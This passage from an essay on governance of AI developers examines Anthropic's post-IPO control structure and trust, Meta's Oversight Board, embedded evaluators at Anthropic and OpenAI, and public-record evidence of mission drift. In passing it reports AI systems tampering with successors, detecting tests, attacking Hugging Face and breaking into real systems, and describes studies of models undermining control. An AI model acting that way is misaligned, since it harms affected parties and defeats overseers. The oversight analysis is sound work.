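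New stock cannot dilute the founders' share, and each founder keeps a say in how it votes even after giving away most of their own stock. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group does not include Mann, an eighth person whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder.

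The share changed who fills the seats that the trust does not control.

| Seats on the board | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | General shareholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% |
| 1 | Holders of preferred shares, who were investors | The same general vote |
| 4 | The trust | The trust, but the board can contest its choice for one seat |

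Before the listing, outside investors could choose one director. Now the founders can fill that seat too, as long as they agree among themselves. According to the filing, buyers of ordinary shares would generally be unable to affect any election or other vote.

None of this is institutional drift in the strict sense, because Anthropic acted openly. It asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and then described it in a public document. Anyone could object, and some did. But The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that the company's leaders had never held extra voting power before. The test that fits drift toward dominance is whether others can still remove the leaders as easily as before, and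 by that test the change counts as a loss. Investors have given up their only guaranteed board seat, and public shareholders never had one.

The founders argue that investors are the greater danger. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, quotes the filing as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A company whose owners can replace its directors will find it hard to delay a profitable model. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock on Zinner's figures, and neither has a vote on general matters. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their holding. All of this makes it harder for outsiders to corrupt the company, but it also makes it harder for them to correct it, which is the greater concern if the founders drift.

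Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so that nobody could replace all the directors in one year. Many companies once used such boards to fend off hostile takeovers. Staggered terms would protect a board whether it was holding the company to its mission or had forgotten it.

### Who can overrule the trust

Assessments of whether stockholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have changed with each new document. In 2023 the trust's designers wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued from such passages that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. After the company's charter became available, a 2024 follow-up discussion, *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*,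 described the charter as somewhat reassuring. Changing the trust's powers in the charter required the approval of at least 75% of the board, so directors elected by the trust could block a change once there were enough of them. The separate trust agreement, which was not public, might still contain an easier way to change the trust's powers.

In June 2026, a paper described by Fortune called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. That October, loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished. A second unpublished contract, a voting agreement, might have required the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

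The October filing disclosed another check on the trust, which applies to one of its four directors. When the trust wants to appoint this "designated" director, or remove one who has done nothing wrong, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse. The decision then goes to a vote of the company's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the American news site TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Most listed companies must keep executives off such a committee, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

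The designated seat matters because the founders can fill three seats and the trust can fill three without anyone's approval. If the two sides fought over control, the seventh director would decide the outcome, and the employees could choose that director. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards.

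A staff vote could help correct drift or help entrench it. Employees who had noticed drift could side with the trust against management. But employees also own stock, work for the people whose judgement they would be rejecting, and may have drifted along with them. At OpenAI in 2023, almost the whole staff sided with the chief executive against directors who had more information than they did. Anthropic's rules formalize a version of the staff pressure that defeated OpenAI's board, though they require a vote on a single named person, which is harder to turn into a threat of mass resignation.

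Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale closed two days later. The structure came through the listing as planned. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the pricing, still gave the trust a majority of the board and the founders 50.1% of the general vote. Zinner confirmed both arrangements after the sale. Any change now needs agreement from several parties, which protects the trust from a quick attack but also makes its weaknesses harder to fix.

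### The trustees' time, expertise and ties

The trust had four members at the time of the listing, with one place empty. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating; and Ben Bernanke, an economist who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Bernanke was chair when the New York Fed missed the financial crisis, so he has seen from the top of the Federal Reserve how supervision can fail.

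The trustees are accomplished, but Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation and Stubbs has a university post. None has made a career of AI safety, although the filing lists that first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an older critique of the company, made a similar complaint about at least one of the directors the trust had elected. A trustee can ask why a test that took six weeks last year takes four now without understanding neural networks, but only if someone tells her about the change and she has time to read what they send.

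The trustees hold no stake in Anthropic, so its share price doesn't affect their wealth. This is the strongest point in the trust's favour. But a trustee who might one day want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he went easy on the company beforehand. A waiting period before trustees can take such jobs, like the one for senior bank examiners, would put little burden on the trust.

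Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described a trust that could fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed rules. The trust also does not have to report to the public. Its only well-documented acts are appointments, and if it has ever told Anthropic's leaders that the company was moving away from its mission, no outsider knows what it said or how the leaders responded.

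The mission is also a vague standard. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), experts say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. A company could become slightly less cautious every year and sincerely describe each year's conduct as responsible development. The trustees would be more likely to notice if they wrote down now, in terms that someone could check later, what they would consider a departure from the mission.

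A defender of the trust could reply that its task is to choose good directors, who hire and supervise the managers, and that it was never meant to inspect anything itself. If the directors fail, it can replace most of the board. On this view, the trustees' limited time and technical knowledge are tolerable, because shareholders in ordinary companies have no more of either. That is a reasonable defence of the trust as a substitute for shareholders, but it means someone else, perhaps METR or another evaluator, has to detect the drift and report it to the trustees.

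### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone further than any AI developer in letting outsiders overrule it, though only on a narrow subject. Its Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post. When the board rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta must comply. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer in public but may reject.

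Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The company therefore cannot cut off the pay of members whose decisions it dislikes, although it decides whether to add more when the money runs low. Meta's control over information has been a bigger problem. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven.

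Later that year the board encountered a clear case of drift. Facebook's cross-check programme gave prominent users an extra review before the company enforced its rules against them. It began as a way to avoid embarrassing mistakes, but by 2020 it covered 5.8 million users, some of whom could break the rules with little consequence. Facebook had told the board that the programme applied to only a small number of decisions. The board learned the true scale when The Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee.

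The board then said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, obtained more information and made 32 recommendations at the end of 2022. Meta agreed to adopt most of them, at least in part. An insider found the drift, not the board, even though the board had money, independence and binding powers. But once the documents were public, the board could demand an explanation in a way that a newspaper could not, and it kept working on the matter for a year after press coverage had faded.

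The board has less influence when Meta changes direction openly. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, without showing that it had studied their effects on human rights. The new policies stayed largely in place because the board can make binding decisions only about individual posts, not about Meta's rules.

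### Whether AI developers should copy the board

In July 2026, Oversight Board members Yoshino and Lemos proposed that AI developers adopt parts of the board's design. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The 75% is the board's own count, and Meta may have left out what mattered in the recommendations it only partly adopted. Yoshino and Lemos are judging their own institution, though they admit that it is "far from perfect".

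One proposal is for independent bodies that would take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Developers would fund them irrevocably. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and could be removed only for cause. Each body would have a defined remit and a duty to act, and the company would have to respond publicly to both its binding decisions and its advice. Under the proposal, each body would also need a standard that the company cannot change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law as such a standard, alongside Meta's own rules.

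Anthropic's trust does poorly against that list. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" but say that it operates almost entirely out of public view, that its trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. Fixed terms would make a dissenting trustee safer, and published reasons would let outsiders see whether the trust's own standards were slipping. But Anthropic's trust can elect directors and, through them, perhaps remove executives, while the Oversight Board has never been able to do either at Meta. An AI developer could combine such powers with transparency by having its trust publish each year what it asked management to do and how management replied.

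A harder problem is that the Oversight Board decides individual cases, and drift seldom produces one. A user whose post is removed knows immediately and can appeal. The post is a few lines long, anyone can read it, and Meta can restore it the next day. But when a developer shortens its safety tests or gives a few executives sole use of its best model, nobody is notified, and the people affected may never find out. Developers also cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. A board for AI would therefore have to open inquiries without waiting for a complaint, see internal company records, and accept referrals from employees, as Meta's board in effect did when it took up Haugen's documents.

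## Evaluators and auditors working inside AI developers

A board that opened its own inquiries into an AI developer would still need people who could understand the company's internal records. Few outsiders can do this, and until 2026 most of them spent their time testing nearly finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessment as evaluations of frontier models that help confirm the company's safety claims. Some evaluators had less than a week to test a model before its release.

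Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have started bringing evaluators into their offices. A fully embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a long period, with access close to an employee's. Several of the new arrangements fall well short of that.

### From the finished model to the company

Evaluators used to test the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of a model before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. First, developers use their models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious harm during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Second, models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Third, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. For example, they depend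 on whether the company monitors every use of a model and what staff do when they see something worrying.

Apollo cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 for the last point. It also points to a recent case in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

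Apollo's argument is convincing up to a point, since a test run after an incident can't prevent it. But the argument doesn't show that an evaluator working inside OpenAI would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own staff were already there and didn't prevent it. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument.

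A better argument for outsiders is that they can work at several companies. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party could learn. But looking for signs that a model is scheming takes different skills from building a model, and an outside group can develop those skills and apply them at many developers. It could also notice that one company had become laxer than the others. As Apollo says, this works only if outside review becomes normal rather than a one-off deal with one willing company.

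Under Amodei's September pledge, embedded evaluators would have three jobs: verifying that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and their training process. Only the first is directly about institutional drift. A team could find every flaw in a model without learning that the company had halved the time allowed for safety testing over the past two years.

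The 2026 incidents in which models entered real systems during tests give mixed evidence on whether insiders or outsiders notice problems first. Anthropic's staff found four cases by searching the company's own records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Outsiders had built all four tests. UK government testers reported a separate case. At OpenAI, METR took part in investigating the Hugging Face attack after it happened. Insiders found most of the cases where it is clear who noticed first, but they found them by looking back later.

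### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), describes their access to tools and systems as nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

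METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove non-public information, but METR can then tell readers that information was removed and whether any of its findings depended significantly on it.

Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That is a sensible minimum, but Accenture has also been Anthropic's business partner since December 2025, helping clients adopt Claude. Under the UK's corporate governance code, such a relationship would count against a director's independence, and there seems to be little reason to hold an evaluator to a looser standard.

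Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests may matter most for detecting drift, because six people who ask different questions every quarter will learn a lot about Anthropic but may never learn how it is changing.

### What METR's reviews found and changed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before it started working inside the company. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

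The first covered a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own initiative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues. Most of the review is about what the models could do, but METR also interviewed key employees and asked a question about the company itself, which was whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it.

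The review of the February 2026 report was more critical. Anthropic wanted to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research and development, an ability that might make AI advance dangerously fast. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer measured its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

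METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems behind that sentence:

- Five of the 16 had first given an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to those five, and not to the eleven whose answers were reassuring.
- One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold.
- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
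- The survey's title and opening told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a dangerous level of capability in or out.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the months in which the public had used the model without automating a dangerous field of research.

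METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The case still shows how doubts can disappear without dishonesty. Nearly a third of the respondents expressed some doubt at first, but the published summary mentioned none. Similarly, NASA's engineers filled pages with odd results that reached headquarters as a single line. The case may also show a second kind of drift. A company that once ruled out a danger with demanding tests and now does so with a short survey has lowered its standard of proof, even if its written threshold is the same. METR criticised the survey but did not describe the problem this way.

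Anthropic's response was fairly good. METR expected the company to correct the sentence about the survey, so it dropped one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. The rules then in force let Anthropic block publication, but it allowed the review to appear without redactions. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto, and it had such an agreement by October.

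The amount of published evidence did not increase as METR gained more rights. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement about what it shows.

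This may be hard to avoid, because a reviewer who sees more of a company's secrets can publish a smaller share of what she knows. Closer access therefore makes METR better informed but also harder for anyone else to check.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Of METR's findings, this comes closest to detecting drift, because METR compared Anthropic's position with a standard the company had set for itself. One disagreement over ambiguous evidence does not amount to drift, but the same finding in three consecutive reports would show a pattern that no single review could reveal. METR's five dated reviews are a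 good start on the record needed to find such a pattern.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Their tasks are narrower than the pledge suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align or control them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model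 learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence of mind, but an assessor that might be bought by the company it assesses would not meet any accountant's test of independence in appearance.

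Whether these arrangements could reveal institutional drift depends on what the reviewers examine.

| Arrangement | What the reviewers examine | Model or institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Mainly the model |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | The model |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run; a later assessment of the company's monitoring | The model first, then a company control |
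| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of the company's own tests | Partly the institution |
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk reports and how far AI speeds up its research | Both |

Transluce's work is the most promising of the OpenAI assessments for detecting institutional drift, because a company's tests are part of its conduct. A six-week review could show that a test is weak, but not that it was stronger last year, unless the team also asks for the old versions. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which could be compared with the first.

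Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. The team has access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. It can ask for more, and will report its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

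Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The second restriction is more troubling, since Apollo's main argument for embedding was that some of the worst risks arise from models in internal use.

The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee directly. This is a strength because the committee normally relies on what management shows it, and it will now have at least one report that management did not write.

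Transluce itself says that none of this is employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects to the narrow scope and points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when it didn't have to choose any. But he notes that the company presented the programme as meeting its White House commitments and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects OpenAI is backing away from that pledge.

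OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It may well do so, since the pledge is two and a half months old and pilots usually start small. The risk is that the pilot's terms quietly become permanent. Because the pledge has a date and a plain meaning, an outsider can check in a year, without any access, whether it has been kept.

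### Publishing what employees say

Apollo has agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters a great deal for detecting drift, although if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose Apollo's team talks to twelve engineers, and eight of them mention that a safety review that used to take two days now takes an afternoon. Nobody decided on the change, so there is no memo. The team asks OpenAI to confirm it. The manager who answers has gotten used to the change along with everyone else, remembers that reviews have always varied in length, and declines in good faith. Apollo could then look for calendar entries or old review notes, but only if its access covers them. If it doesn't, readers of the published report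 might learn that OpenAI declined to attest to something, but not what it was.

The rule would work much better for a sudden event, such as a model deleting files, because such events usually leave a record. Evidence of gradual change is often preserved only in people's memories of how things used to be, which makes staff accounts the main source.

OpenAI has a fair argument for some rule of this kind. An employee may be mistaken, repeating gossip or holding a grudge, and a company can't easily defend itself against an anonymous remark. Carmen Segarra's recordings at the New York Fed raised the same difficulty. But a rule could guard against this in other ways, such as by letting Apollo publish what a majority of its interviewees said independently, alongside OpenAI's reply. Currently, OpenAI decides whether most oral evidence about it can appear.

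Under a second rule, OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. An engineer with a concern about her manager would probably not talk to Apollo under those conditions. According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally.

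Employees may also be more nervous than they were. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. All three say they followed the company's norms as they stood at the time. They are giving one side of a dispute, but their central complaint doesn't depend on who was right. Careful employees will avoid all contact with outsiders if they can't tell which contacts are allowed.

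The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the firings as an excuse to narrow their access. It also asked for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help reviewers as much as staff. The following month, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors.

### Gyges against METR

The sharpest criticism of embedding came in September, before the first evaluator had started work inside a developer. Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because of personal ties, too few staff, free use of the company's models, and access that the company can revoke.

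Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the company she was auditing would generally count as conflicted. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under such rules. METR has disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies, but disclosure probably does little against unconscious bias. METR could do more by assigning each company staff who have no social ties to it, although it might struggle to find them in such a small field.

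If Anthropic had 3,000 employees, METR's six people would amount to one for every 500. They can't watch everything, but a small team can learn a lot from records if it chooses well what to look at. According to the *Updates* page, a single METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in three weeks. METR can also hire more people, because when Gyges wrote, it had around $71 million to spend from commitments made in the previous six months.

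That money is also relevant to the third point, because METR could use it to pay for at least part of the model use it now gets free. But it could not buy access to unreleased models anywhere else. Relying on developers for that access is probably the more serious form of dependence for an evaluator whose reputation comes from seeing what others can't.

Gyges's best argument is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as the precedent, enter a bank under the law, and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges finds the comparison so misleading that it looks to him like an attempt to evade oversight.

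One reply is that METR never claimed the role, as *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* made clear well before the pledge. That defends METR but not Amodei, who chose the comparison. A second reply is that dismissing METR now would embarrass Anthropic. The prospect of embarrassment would deter the company from ending the arrangement abruptly, but it would do less to stop it from narrowing METR's role a little at each renewal, which is how such an arrangement would drift.

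METR has one advantage over American bank examiners, which is that it publishes its findings, while they keep theirs about individual banks confidential. Its November disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold was public within weeks of the team's arrival, and NPR reports that its findings on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research have led to calls for new regulation. A thoroughly captured evaluator would not have published the disagreement or the findings. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic, but METR can inform people who might.

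### The White House accord and levels of assurance

The White House accord should extend outside review beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, but its deadlines are in an odd order. According to Reuters, the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to agree on minimum standards for the internal controls the auditors are to check. Board committees are to review compliance at about the time the standards appear.

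The announcements also do not specify how much an auditor must be able to see, who counts as independent, whether anyone will publish the results, or what happens if an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and might annoy the administration. In its summary of the pledge, Anthropic refers to partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators", but an auditor checks conduct against a standard, while an evaluator may only test a model. OpenAI treats its four assessments as meeting the commitment, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If they do meet it, a company could comply without letting any outsider examine how it makes decisions.

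*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for third-party audits, defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

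On that scale, OpenAI's pilots are probably close to the first level. METR's work at Anthropic is more continuous, but it still relies on the company's good faith. For example, METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five surveyed employees.

The levels are useful because "we have an outside auditor" can mean almost anything. A company could state its level, and everyone could see if it later fell. For detecting drift, though, the scale combines resistance to deception with repeated review, and these matter in different cases. Resistance to deception is essential when a leader is gathering power on purpose. When drift is unplanned, nobody is hiding anything, and an auditor mainly needs to keep coming back and comparing the company with its old records. A developer could offer repeated reviews quite cheaply, years before anyone works out how to run an audit at the fourth level.

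### What the law requires

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The law that replaced it and the rules in New York and the European Union require less.

| Rules | What they require of outside review | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. They need not use any. | January 2026 |
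| New York, RAISE Act | Similar disclosure, plus a new state office to oversee large developers | January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that sign the code must have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions. The Commission can also evaluate models itself. | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

Under the California law, a developer that used no outside evaluators would comply by reporting that it had used none. The law does more against drift by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can also fine a developer for not following its framework. Outside reviewers therefore have dated versions of the company's standard and an explanation of each material change, which is more than the examiners of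 most organisations have.

New York's law puts its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office's staff will have colleagues who know from experience what regulatory capture looks like. Unlike METR and Apollo, the office will also be a public body with legal powers. How much its staff see will depend on how it uses those powers, and it has not yet started.

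The EU code comes closest to requiring outside review, but it has two exceptions. A developer can skip independent evaluators if its model is at least similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The first exception could allow drift. If each model counts as similarly safe to the one before, a developer could release several generations without an outside test, even if the last model differed greatly from the first. Comparing every new model with the last one that outsiders tested would be a sensible safeguard.

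Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. Unlike any embedded evaluator, the European Commission can use the Act to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the experts would examine the model rather than the company. None of these three sets of rules requires a developer to let an outsider investigate whether the company still works as it did when it wrote its safety policy.

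## Detecting drift at AI developers from public records and staff accounts

People with no inside access to an AI developer can compare what it publishes now with what it published before. They need only dated copies, which tax authorities, web archives and sometimes the companies themselves keep. This is the simplest way to use a fixed baseline, and it has revealed changes that got little attention at the time.

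### OpenAI's mission statement

American charities state their mission in a public tax filing every year, and the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used software to highlight every changed word in the statements from OpenAI's nine filings for 2016 to 2024. He found that OpenAI had revised the text five times.

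| Filing for | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Dropped the wish to share its plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Would build safe AI itself, where it had wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 | Added the word "safely" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence that doesn't mention safety or profit |

In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI still described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A year later, its entire mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

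The 2024 filing became public in November 2025. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the deletion while reviewing the filing. About three months after its release, he wrote that few outlets beyond highly specialised ones had reported the change.

OpenAI explained the new wording before most people noticed it, in a December 2024 post on its structure. It said that it rephrased its mission around 2019, when it set up a profit-making arm, and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" (OpenAI, 2024). The new sentence was already in OpenAI's 2018 charter, next to a commitment to do the research needed to make advanced AI safe. The tax form had therefore been out of date for years, so the deletion is poor evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety in 2024 than in 2023.

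Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but her own list shows the word only for 2022 and 2023. Earlier filings used the phrase "safe AI technology". Anyone who compared only the last two versions could mistake "safely" for a founding promise, which is a reason to check the first version too.

The deletion may still matter, because OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Ebrahim argues that they will be hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

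OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and the next day Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared them with the 2018 charter. In the charter, OpenAI had promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building advanced AI first. The new principles don't include that promise, though they do include a pledge to be transparent about when and how the principles change. The two documents have different titles, so the omission doesn't quite amount to a repeal. But this was probably the most demanding promise in the charter, and a company that still meant to keep it would have good reason to repeat it.

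### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles included a list headed "Applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights.

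The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to a copy in the Internet Archive. Google removed it on 4 February, and *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported the change the same day. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) also compared the earlier and later versions, using screenshots.

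In Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post published with the change, two executives wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. When Tiku and De Vynck asked specifically about weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson declined to answer and referred them to the post. A year later Google (2026) described the revision as reflecting "our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". Google explained its general reasons but said much less about what it would now be willing to do.

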